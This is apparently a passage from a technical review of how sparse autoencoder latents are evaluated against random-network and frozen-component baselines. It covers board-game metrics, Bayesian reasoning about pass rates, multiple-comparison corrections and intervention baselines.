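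Board games also come with a ready-made list of properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3". With 12 types of piece and 64 squares, chess has 768 of them, and Othello, with two colours of disc, has 128. Karvonen and colleagues could therefore score autoencoders without any written descriptions. They used two measures:

- Coverage takes each property, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages these latents' F1 scores.
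- Board reconstruction first picks out latents that are at least 95% precise for some property in 1,000 games. It then uses them to fill in the board in another 1,000 games and computes the F1 score of the result.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
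| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each figure is the best result for that method. Reconstruction shows the clearest difference, with random networks scoring close to zero. Knowing the last token helps little in reconstructing a board that depends on dozens of moves.

The Othello coverage scores are less convincing. Over a whole game, discs fill about half of the board on average, so each colour occupies a given square about a quarter of the time. A detector that always output "yes" would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.4. The random network's score of 0.27 therefore isn't evidence that it represents the board, and the trained network's 0.52 is only modestly better than 0.4. The reconstruction measure avoids this problem by requiring high precision.

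The linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled positions, show that the trained networks contain nearly all of the board information. The autoencoders found much of it, but even in the trained networks, many of their latents responded to surface properties such as particular tokens. If a language model had judged descriptions of these latents, it might well have given them high scores.

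These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues. A latent for the written move "Nf3" is easy to describe and would exist in a random network, but it isn't a reliable sign that a knight is on f3 twenty moves later. The board-game measures have the drawback that somebody must list the properties in advance. Ordinary text has no such list, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of properties may have left out things the networks represent.

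### A failed test or a correct description

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out what a model has learned. One could conclude that the interpretability score has failed, because it should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. An early version of Heap and colleagues' paper similarly suggested that the autoencoders themselves offer limited insight into the computations a model has learned.

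But the score arguably worked as intended. It measures whether a description predicts where a latent is active, and "the ampersand" does predict this. The text contains ampersands, the random network represents them differently from other tokens, and the autoencoder learns a latent for them. A trained network also has to distinguish its tokens, so it would be odd if its autoencoder had no such latents.

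A high score is good evidence that a latent responds to what its description names, but weak evidence that training produced the latent, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it in a computation. Heap and colleagues are more careful about this in the final version of their paper. They say average scores can't establish that autoencoders capture anything beyond what a random network would provide, but they don't claim that autoencoders capture nothing more.

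The trained and random models have similar average scores but different kinds of latents. The trained model's average of 0.85 includes latents for single words in its early layers and for broader themes in its later ones, while the random models' averages of 0.84 to 0.87 come largely from latents for single tokens at every depth. The difference between the averages, which is about zero, therefore doesn't measure how much the trained model has learned.

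A fairer comparison would control for the current token. For each latent, a researcher can make a table of its average activation on each token in one set of texts, then use the table to predict its activations in another set. The table should predict the activations of most latents in a random network well. If a description of a trained latent predicts its activations better than the table does, the latent depends on context in a way that the description captures.

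A researcher can apply the same idea to fuzzing and detection by choosing inactive texts that contain the latent's top token, so that knowing the token is not enough to score well. For many latents in a random network, such texts would be hard to find, because the latent is active nearly every time the token appears.

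## Sparse autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder in three different ways. The best of these three baselines had an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. That baseline still learns a great deal, so its result is not strong evidence that the score is independent of learning.

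### What each baseline can still learn

| Variant | Encoder | Decoder columns |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Learned | Learned |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Learned, but each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start |
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random |
| Frozen encoder | Random | Learned |

Interpretability tests use only a latent's activations, which the encoder computes, so a latent whose decoder column is frozen at random values can still have a learned theme.

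Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random decoder columns, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so activating that column's latent when the feature is present slightly reduces the reconstruction error. Training can't move the frozen column closer to the feature, but it can turn the latent's encoder row to point straight at the feature. The latent would then detect the feature well, even though it adds mostly noise to the reconstruction.

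### The scores

Korznikov and colleagues trained every variant on the same 500 million tokens of web text, mainly using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents and used one of two common designs: BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations in a batch of tokens, or JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent.

The interpretability test used 200 latents drawn at random from each variant, excluding any active less than once in a million tokens. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated the latent. Fifty of them did, at varying strengths, and the other 50 were random texts that didn't. The score is accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.5.

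These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 latents active per token:

| Variant | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | Plotted only | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

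The main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder, while the abstract gives 0.87 for the best baseline. Both are close to the score for full training. If individual latents vary as much as they did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the difference between two averages of 200 latents each has a standard error of about 0.014, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

The appendix tables don't include interpretability scores, so there are no exact means for the other two baselines. But the frozen encoder's mean can't be higher than 0.79, which it would reach only if 30% of the latents scored 1 and all the others scored 0.7. The real mean is probably much lower.

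The abstract compares full training with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Its figures for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and its figure for probing from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matched full training on all three. The soft-frozen decoder did worse than full training on probing, and the frozen decoder did much worse on editing.

### How far a column can move

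A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the random start. But a column at that limit has the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length one at right angles to it. Training can choose any such $\mathbf{v}$, so the column can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it had nothing to do with at the start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. The learned overlap can therefore be almost 30 times the typical random one. Even a limit of 0.95 would allow an overlap of 0.31.

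The difference is larger still for reconstruction. The share of a feature's squared length that a single column can rebuild is the square of their cosine, which is 36% for the soft-frozen column and 0.04% for a typical random one. Several soft-frozen columns can also lean towards the same feature. If $m$ of them are equally active and their random parts are at right angles to one another, the cosine between their sum and the feature is

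$$\frac{0.6\,m}{\sqrt{(0.6\,m)^2 + 0.64\,m}}.$$

This is 0.83 for four columns and 0.90 for eight. With 160 latents active per token, the autoencoder has some room to represent features this way. Each of the columns would then belong to a latent with a real theme.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't be learning meaningful directions. They calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 columns starts with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature. They conclude that the good results must come from combining nearly fixed random directions efficiently. The calculation is sound, but it only rules out columns that end up pointing exactly at the feature, and a column can be useful without doing so.

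The paper's own results suggest that the learned part matters. With uniformly random starting directions, the frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance. Letting each column move, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8, raised this to 79%, more than four-fifths of the way to the fully trained decoder's 85%. If the decoder worked mainly because of its random directions, letting them move should have made little difference.

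They chose the limit of 0.8 because of how ordinary autoencoders train. After 10% of training, a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. At that point, the cosines between its columns and their starting points were still concentrated near 0.8. They call this lazy training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a related pattern when compute is limited, in which reconstruction can look finished while columns from different random starts are hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries.

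Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the decoder's columns have learned particular features. But if an ordinary autoencoder's columns typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their initial values early in training, the soft-frozen decoder is closer to a partly trained decoder than to a random one.

### The frozen encoder as a random baseline

The frozen encoder is the closest of the three to a random direction with a threshold, because training the decoder can't change which texts activate a latent most.

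With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, an average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens. In the earlier example of a random direction through a thousand topics, a threshold of 3 leaves about the same share of contexts active, and 41% of them are about cricket. On a balanced test, the label "cricket" would fit 41% of the active texts and almost none of the inactive ones, for a score of about 0.70. A random direction can therefore reach the cutoff that 30% of the frozen-encoder latents passed, if similar texts form tight clusters. Most of the latents in Gemma scored lower.

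Some of the latents that passed look convincing. Korznikov and colleagues show examples from the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, with descriptions such as "names of sports teams" and "words expressing kindness". These examples came from the highest-scoring latents, so they show that clear themes can occur without full training, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Drawing the random encoder's rows with the covariance of the activations reduced the variance explained from 48% to 11%. One likely reason is that many latents then respond to the same inputs, the problem with covariance-matched directions described earlier. For each baseline, Korznikov and colleagues used whichever way of drawing random directions performed better, which slightly favors the baselines over full training.

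Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, found a clear difference between learned and random dictionaries when using latents from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. One language model names a latent, and another tries to pick out the passages that activate it, given only the name. A name passes if the correlation between the second model's yes-or-no answers and the truth is at least 0.7, which would mean 85% accuracy on a balanced test with equal error rates. Only 1,772 of the 11,082 named latents passed. The share of features that could be named fell by roughly half when Shen fitted the predictor to a random dictionary or to neurons instead.

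An interpretability score can therefore distinguish full training from random directions. It is much worse at distinguishing full training from training that learns the encoder but only part of each column, which is less surprising.

### Probing and editing

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. It picks the latents whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the baselines do well because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

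With one latent, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. Chanin calculates that two single runs of this test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the gap of 0.03 is weak evidence that the trained autoencoder is better. With five latents, the required difference is only 0.012, and the gap was 0.05. The soft-frozen decoder, which closely matched full training on interpretability, was 0.13 behind. Chanin's thresholds come from another autoencoder for the same layer, so they are only a guide.

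Chanin also tested probing on synthetic data with known features. Autoencoders with more accurate columns tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.70 when probing with one latent and 0.65 to 0.76 with four. Probing with several latents is therefore a reasonable, though imperfect, measure of learning, and fully trained autoencoders score clearly higher on it than partly frozen ones.

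The editing test, RAVEL, copies the values of selected latents from one word to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leave its output for the language spoken there as French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5.

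At layer 12, the frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's gain over 0.5, and the frozen encoder about two-thirds. The soft-frozen decoder achieved the full gain. The test first trains a mask to select which latents to copy, and this may help imperfect dictionaries. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every variant, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines match full training there only because none of the edits works much better than doing nothing.

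### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on synthetic activations built from known features. They counted a feature as recovered if some column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. In their main result, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

The two figures are easier to reconcile if some features are much more common than others, as they were in this experiment. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The most common 9% would then account for about 75% of all occurrences. An autoencoder could explain most of the variance by learning only those. This supports the criticism of explained variance, but the autoencoder would still have learned the features that matter most for reconstruction.

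The result also depends on the autoencoder's design. In the ICML (machine-learning conference) version of their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that three of four designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of activations on each token, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none. They caution that TopK's success doesn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive.

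### Comparing effects on the network

Learned and frozen decoders differ much more clearly when latents are tested by their effect on the network's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer of an image model from different random starts. Li matched latents between autoencoders by the direction of their columns, removed each latent's contribution in turn, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

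Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder.

Geometry explains most of that zero. Suppose two latents are active on exactly the same tokens, in the same proportions, and their columns have cosine $c$. However strongly the second latent is active, the relative squared difference between their contributions at the layer is at least

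$$1-c^2.$$

This falls to a quarter only if $c$ is at least 0.87, and a random column is almost never that close to its match. Two soft-frozen columns with different starts that both lean towards the same feature would have a cosine of only about 0.36, so they would probably fail as well, even if both latents had perfectly clear themes. Li found that a similar calculation at the edited layer correctly predicted the result for at least 98.7% of trained pairs, so calculations at that layer are a good guide to the output.

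This test measures whether an independently trained autoencoder contains a latent with the same effect, which interpretability scores don't measure. Many fully trained latents also fail the test, so a good description is weak evidence that a latent would reappear after retraining.

### A criticism of the metrics

Korznikov and colleagues have changed how they present their conclusion. The original abstract says that current sparse autoencoders don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, while the ICML abstract says that current metrics aren't enough to certify that the autoencoders have learned meaningful features. The second claim fits the evidence better. The paper's discussion also says that the work is "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

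Korznikov and colleagues are less careful in an online summary, where they describe the frozen components as "randomly initialized and never trained" and say that the baselines match full training on all standard metrics. But the interpretability and editing scores they quote there come from the soft-frozen decoder, in which both the encoder and the decoder train.

They acknowledge that their synthetic features were independent of one another, unlike those in real networks, and that they didn't test related methods such as transcoders. They also ran a small comparison of trained and completely random autoencoders on the image model CLIP. They describe the difference as not always sharp, with ambiguous results at two of the four layers, but they give example images rather than counts.

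Chanin's audit gives the narrower criticism some independent support. Chanin compared four similar autoencoder designs, each trained from three random starts, and could confidently distinguish them on only seven of 34 metrics, which did not include the interpretability score. Chanin also couldn't check that score against known features, because synthetic activations have no accompanying text to describe.

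Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with the same data and several random starts where possible. They also recommend reporting the gap on each metric separately instead of a single pass or fail. For their own results, that would mean reporting a small interpretability gap for the soft-frozen decoder and a large one for the frozen encoder.

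## How much an interpretability score tells you once the baseline is known

A high interpretability score is evidence that a unit is meaningful only if meaningful units get high scores more often than arbitrary ones do. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a unit passes a test if its score is above a threshold, and let $M$ stand for the claim that it is meaningful. Bayes' rule says that

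$$\frac{P(M\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }M\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid M)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }M)}.$$

A pass multiplies the odds that the unit is meaningful by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. The pass rate of arbitrary units estimates the ratio's denominator.

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, about 30% of the latents with frozen random encoders scored above 0.7. Even if every meaningful unit scored above 0.7, a score that high would multiply the odds that a unit is meaningful by only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. That would raise a prior probability of 50% to 77%, or one of 10% to 27%.

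Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. If 90% of meaningful units and 30% of arbitrary ones pass, a pass triples the odds that a unit is meaningful, while a failure divides them by seven, lowering a 50% probability to 12.5%. A test with a high baseline is therefore better for rejecting units than for confirming them. A stricter threshold can reverse this. If 40% of meaningful units and 1% of arbitrary ones score above 0.95, a score that high multiplies the odds by 40, while a lower score changes them little.

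The limit of 3.3 assumes that none of the arbitrary units are meaningful. Whether that holds depends on what "meaningful" means. If it means that training picked out the direction, random directions are by definition not meaningful. If it means only that the unit responds to one theme, some random directions may be meaningful. Suppose 20% are, and all of these pass. The other 80% must then pass at a rate of 12.5% to give 30% overall. The limit rises to 8, so a unit with even odds of being meaningful before the test has at most an 89% chance after passing it.

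The 30% is also an estimate from 200 latents. Its margin of error is about six percentage points, which puts the limit between 2.7 and 4.2. Even if none of 100 random directions pass, the true baseline rate could still be 3%.

Passing two tests multiplies the odds twice only if the tests are independent both among meaningful units and among arbitrary ones. Two independent tests with a limit of 3.3 each would raise a 50% probability to 92%. But detection and fuzzing usually share a description, a judge and a set of texts, so passing both is weaker evidence than that.

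A researcher with many units can also use the baseline without guessing the odds beforehand. If a share $r$ of the method's units pass and a share $b$ of arbitrary ones do, the share of the method's units that are meaningful is at least

$$\frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

In the example from the first section, 60 of 100 learned units looked meaningful. If the baseline is 5%, at least 58 of the 100 are meaningful, including nearly all of the 60 that passed. If the baseline is 55%, as few as 11 may be meaningful, and the other 49 that passed may be meaningless. These figures hold if the method's meaningless units pass as often as arbitrary units do, ignoring sampling error.

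### Comparing average scores

Papers often report a mean score instead of a pass rate. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and their soft-frozen decoder 0.88, on a test where guessing scores 0.5. The baseline's share of the score above chance is

$$\frac{0.88-0.50}{0.90-0.50} = 0.95 .$$

The 95% share for the soft-frozen decoder means that the score depends little on letting the decoder's columns move freely. It doesn't mean that learning accounts for only 5% of the result, because the encoder is still fully learned. For the frozen encoder, whose mean can't exceed 0.79, the share is at most 73% and probably much lower.

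The calculation also assumes that the chance level is right and that every step on the scale is worth the same. The judge was wrong about 12% of texts for one autoencoder and 10% for the other, so one could also describe the gap as one sixth fewer mistakes. The difference has a standard error of about 0.014 from sampling, so the baseline's share could be anywhere from 88% to slightly over 100%.

A small gap between means can hide a group of units that stand out. Suppose the baseline mean is 0.88. A set of trained latents would average 0.90 if five sixths of them scored 0.88 and the rest scored 1.00, or if every latent scored 0.90. Only the first set is sure to contain units worth studying individually. Heap and colleagues' trained networks resembled the first set, since some of their latents combined high token entropy with high scores even though the average scores matched those of random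 networks. Researchers should therefore publish the whole distribution of scores, or at least the share of units above several thresholds.

Calling two means a match also requires enough runs to detect a difference. Korznikov and colleagues trained each variant three times and found that full training did reliably better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs on each side, the tests could have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

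### A baseline for each claim

| Claim | Baseline | What the baseline rules out |
|---|---|---|
| This direction is special | Random directions in the same layer | Most directions would look as good |
| This method finds more than groups of similar inputs | K-means clusters, or the nearest neighbours of random activation vectors | Similarity between inputs is enough |
| The network learned this | The same procedure on a network with random weights | The data and architecture are enough |

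A unit can score higher than one of these baselines but not another. The latent for the ampersand in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* would easily score higher than most random directions. But it came from a network with random weights, so a similar latent in a trained network would be no evidence of learning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test for the last claim. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they checked. The proposed test runs the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks and computes

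$$p = \frac{1+\#\{\text{randomised networks that score at least as high}\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048 if the trained network scores higher than all of them. Multiple comparisons require more. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so testing 12 layers requires at least 239 randomised networks.

In a simple experiment on BERT, researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same for 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the network. The probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than the probes on the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers reliably beat those on the random copies.

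The other layers do contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the comparison measures only what the trained network adds. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from activations in a small Pythia model. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and probes on the embeddings after they had passed through random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random ones, which is evidence that the trained layers preserve or add geographical information.

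Randomising every weight is only one way to build a baseline. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the other weights tests what the trained layers add to the embeddings. Reinitialising a single block tests that block's contribution, and rotating the activations tests whether the individual axes matter. A partly trained network can show when in training a property appears.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) shows how a baseline can narrow a claim without overturning the result. The study used a sparse autoencoder to detect changes in a model's activations after supervised fine-tuning, and found a signal of about 16 standard deviations relative to the variation between runs. A dictionary of 32,768 random directions, with about 50 active at a time as in the autoencoder, gave about 17 on a related measure. Neither detected a change after reinforcement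 learning. The change from fine-tuning is therefore real, but it isn't evidence about the autoencoder's latents. The study used only one random dictionary, so another might do worse.

### What the baseline has to match

A baseline should differ from the units under study only in the property the claim is about. Otherwise, some other difference can create or hide a gap between their scores.

One such difference is how often the units are active. In the clinical-trial study, Shen equalised this by keeping only the 24 largest activations per token for both the autoencoder and the random dictionary. Shen kept two per token for neurons, about the same fraction of a much smaller set.

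The number of units can differ as well. Shen's predictor of a trial's sample size selected 107 latents but 408 random directions. Shen reported results both for all 408 and for the 107 with the largest weights. Sometimes the numbers can't be matched. For predicting whether a trial would be completed, the autoencoder supplied 162 features, but only 96 neurons were active in a suitable share of the trials.

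Chanin compared a trained autoencoder with a random one, matching both the number of latents and how often they were active. The random autoencoder had about 124.5 latents active per token, compared with 124.7 in the trained one. It did much worse on all six benchmarks, including the interpretability score, which fits the weak results for Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder.

Chanin's random autoencoder scored 0.744 on one probing benchmark, where guessing gives about 0.5. Someone who compared a new method only with guessing would credit it with a gain that random directions also provide. Chanin also shuffled the trained autoencoder's decoder columns, so that each latent contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. This made no reliable difference to probing or interpretability scores. Those scores depend only on the encoder, so they can't support a claim about a latent's decoder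 direction.

The units being compared also need the same number of candidate examples, since the 20 best of 161,000 texts will look more coherent than the 20 best of 39. The simplest solution is to sample the same number of active texts for every unit and choose the examples from those. Dictionary size matters whenever the researcher picks the best unit, because a larger dictionary gives more chances of a lucky match.

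A baseline can also match the latents too closely. Differences between real activation vectors are a very strong baseline, so a latent that doesn't beat them may still be meaningful. It helps to report results for both a weak baseline and a strong one.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

In experiments that pushed GPT-2 Small's activation vectors along different directions, uniformly random directions had the least effect on the output, so they are a weak baseline.

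An early improved baseline moved the original vector $\mathbf{x}$ towards a randomly generated vector $\mathbf{x}'$ with realistic covariance. But moving along $\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}$ also removes part of $\mathbf{x}$, and moving all the way to $\mathbf{x}'$ removes all of it. The model may react mainly to this loss. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two randomly generated vectors, $\mathbf{x}'_1-\mathbf{x}'_2$, which doesn't involve $\mathbf{x}$.

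The tests shifted activation vectors by up to 101 units, on about two million tokens. For comparison, two real activation vectors at the same layer are about 82 units apart on average. The old baseline changed the model's output more than the new one did, so part of its effect came from removing the original vector.

The new baseline also largely resolved a puzzle about sparse autoencoders. Replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving the vector the same distance in a uniformly random direction, which had seemed pathological. The effect was generally about normal compared with the new baseline, though it varied by layer.

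Latents from sparser autoencoders had larger effects. In an earlier write-up of the experiments, Daniel (2024) cautions that this may be only because their directions are closer to those along which activations vary most. Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output did no better than ordinary ones, although one might expect them to find the most influential directions. These comparisons use averages, and the pattern was less clear in individual examples.

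Matching the covariance doesn't reproduce everything about real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activation vectors from SAE latents. They behaved more like real vectors when they copied the statistics and geometry of real latent combinations. But they lacked the stability of real vectors, which can be changed slightly with little effect on the model's output.

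### Agreement between training runs

A latent that reappears when the autoencoder is retrained is less likely to be an accident, but some agreement between runs is expected by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with it, so 0.18 is the right baseline for measuring agreement.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every such similarity with the value for random dictionaries. It also measures the gap between reconstruction and reproducibility mentioned earlier. When compute was limited, the similarity between columns from different runs was within 1.5% of the random value, and longer training raised the similarity. The latents' activations and effects took longer to agree, so similar columns alone don't show that two runs found the same latents.

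### The best of thousands

A high score is much less surprising when the unit was chosen as the best of a large set. If the scores of arbitrary units follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 1,000 units will score about 0.87, and the best of 16,000 about 0.95.

If a unit passes a test, the probability that it is a real detector depends partly on the odds before the test, by Bayes' rule. Suppose one of 10,000 units detects sarcasm and always passes the test, while 0.1% of the others pass by luck. About 11 units will pass, so each has only about a 9% chance of being the real detector. A pass multiplies the odds by 1,000, but they started at about 1 in 10,000.

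*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a close parallel to the salmon experiment in a language model. Using 300 film-review sentences, it tested many principal components at every layer of a randomly initialised BERT for a correlation with sentiment. It deliberately made no correction for multiple comparisons, and several components passed at the usual 5% level, as expected by chance.

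A researcher has three good ways to correct for choosing a unit because it scored well. The first is to test the selected unit on new data, which removes most of the advantage of a lucky first score. The second is to run the same search over an equally large set of arbitrary units and compare the best unit from each set. The third is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected units that are mistakes.

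*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) took the last approach, using a method called knockoffs. The method gives each latent an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. To be selected, a latent has to be more useful than the copies. Of 512 highly active latents in Pythia-70M, the method selected 129 as relevant to sentiment. The target false discovery rate was 10%, so about 13 of the 129 should be mistakes.

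That guarantee depends on a good model of how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which fits typical latents poorly because they are zero on most tokens. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of latents carry no signal about sentiment, but the method's failure to select them doesn't show that. The method tests whether latents are associated with a label, not whether one can describe them.

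### Scores that overlook bad descriptions

A baseline can be high partly because the score hardly penalises vague descriptions, so arbitrary units do well when given them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces two checks for this. Both checks start from a correct description of a neuron, represented by the list of inputs that the description fits.

- The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, which makes the description too narrow.
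- The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes the description too broad.

A good score should fall in both cases. The study counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, using neurons and probes from eight image and language settings as well as simulated neurons. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. A separate experiment on neurons with known functions measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

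| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Plain accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half top examples | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

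Only five of the 18 scores passed: the first three in the table, cosine similarity, and the overlap ratio from *Network Dissection*. Most of the scores used to compare neurons, latents and random directions failed.

Rare activation is the main reason. Suppose a unit is active in 100 of 100,000 texts, and a description fits those 100 plus another 100 at random. The unit is inactive in half of the texts that fit the description, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. But the description still rules out 99.9% of the inactive texts, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. Simulation scoring has the same weakness when half of the examples are top examples, as with the earlier neuron for "2000".

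A test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts measures balanced accuracy, so it also fails to penalise broad descriptions. Switching to F1 on the same 100 texts would not help, because too few of them are inactive. A judge that makes no mistakes on 50 inactive texts could still have a true error rate of almost 6% on such texts. If the unit is active in one text out of 1,000, then anywhere from under 2% to 100% of the texts that fit the description could activate it. Catching broad descriptions requires either many more inactive texts or inactive texts chosen to resemble the active ones.

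These checks are a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that passing them doesn't prove a score reliable. Their main tests add and remove inputs at random, while real mistakes follow a pattern. However, they got almost the same results when they replaced a concept with a broader one, such as a superclass.

### A high baseline does not make a unit meaningless

Several contributors to an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defended sparse autoencoders by arguing that the random-network results show a flaw in the evaluation rather than in the autoencoders. One expected latents from trained networks to be much better on closer inspection.

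If 90% of meaningful units and 90% of arbitrary ones pass a test, passing it doesn't change the odds that an individual unit is meaningful. The fact that random directions also have coherent top examples therefore doesn't weaken the case for units with good independent evidence, such as the curve detectors in image classifiers.

But by the same calculation, finding that 90% of a method's units are interpretable doesn't support the method if 90% of arbitrary units are interpretable too. A paper arguing for the method needs other evidence. One contributor offered a latent that responds to a token's position, which they said a random transformer would not have. That is a good kind of evidence, but it needs the same control, because some networks receive position information directly in their embeddings and might have such a latent without training.

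### Interventions need baselines too

Intervening on a unit tests how the network uses it, which looking at the unit's top examples can't do. But almost any large enough change to a network's activations will affect its output, so an effect means little without a baseline to compare it with.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* tested latents from a small network that predicts the implied volatility of stock options, a measure of how much the market expects prices to move. The usual analysis found five groups of concepts that reappeared across training runs. Simple probes on the latents explained 27% to 49% of the variance in four non-geometric quantities on new data.

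The study then changed individual latents and compared the effects with those of randomly chosen latents. One group, which concerned how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price, had 4.49 times the baseline effect (p < 0.001). The other groups had no more effect than random latents, even though the probes could read most of them. A combination of two groups also beat 300 random pairs (p = 0.030). This result is weaker because five groups form ten pairs, and ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about a quarter of the time.

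The random baseline also depends on theSize of the intervention. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) pushed the model along directions from 15 sparse autoencoders and measured how much of an intended change in its output each achieved. At a strength chosen beforehand, a random push of the same length achieved 13.4% of the change, and all 15 autoencoders did better. At higher strengths, the random push reached 48%. If the paper had reported only the strongest result for each autoencoder, much of that result would have reflected the size of the push.

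Only two of the 15 beat a stronger baseline, the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, which takes almost no computation. Training the same autoencoder from a different random start changed the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a single run is weak evidence about the method.

An intervention with no effect is also hard to interpret. Suppose two neurons each copy the same input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. Switching off one neuron doesn't change the output, although the network uses both. Switching off both would reveal their role, but in a large network it may be hard to know which units to test together.

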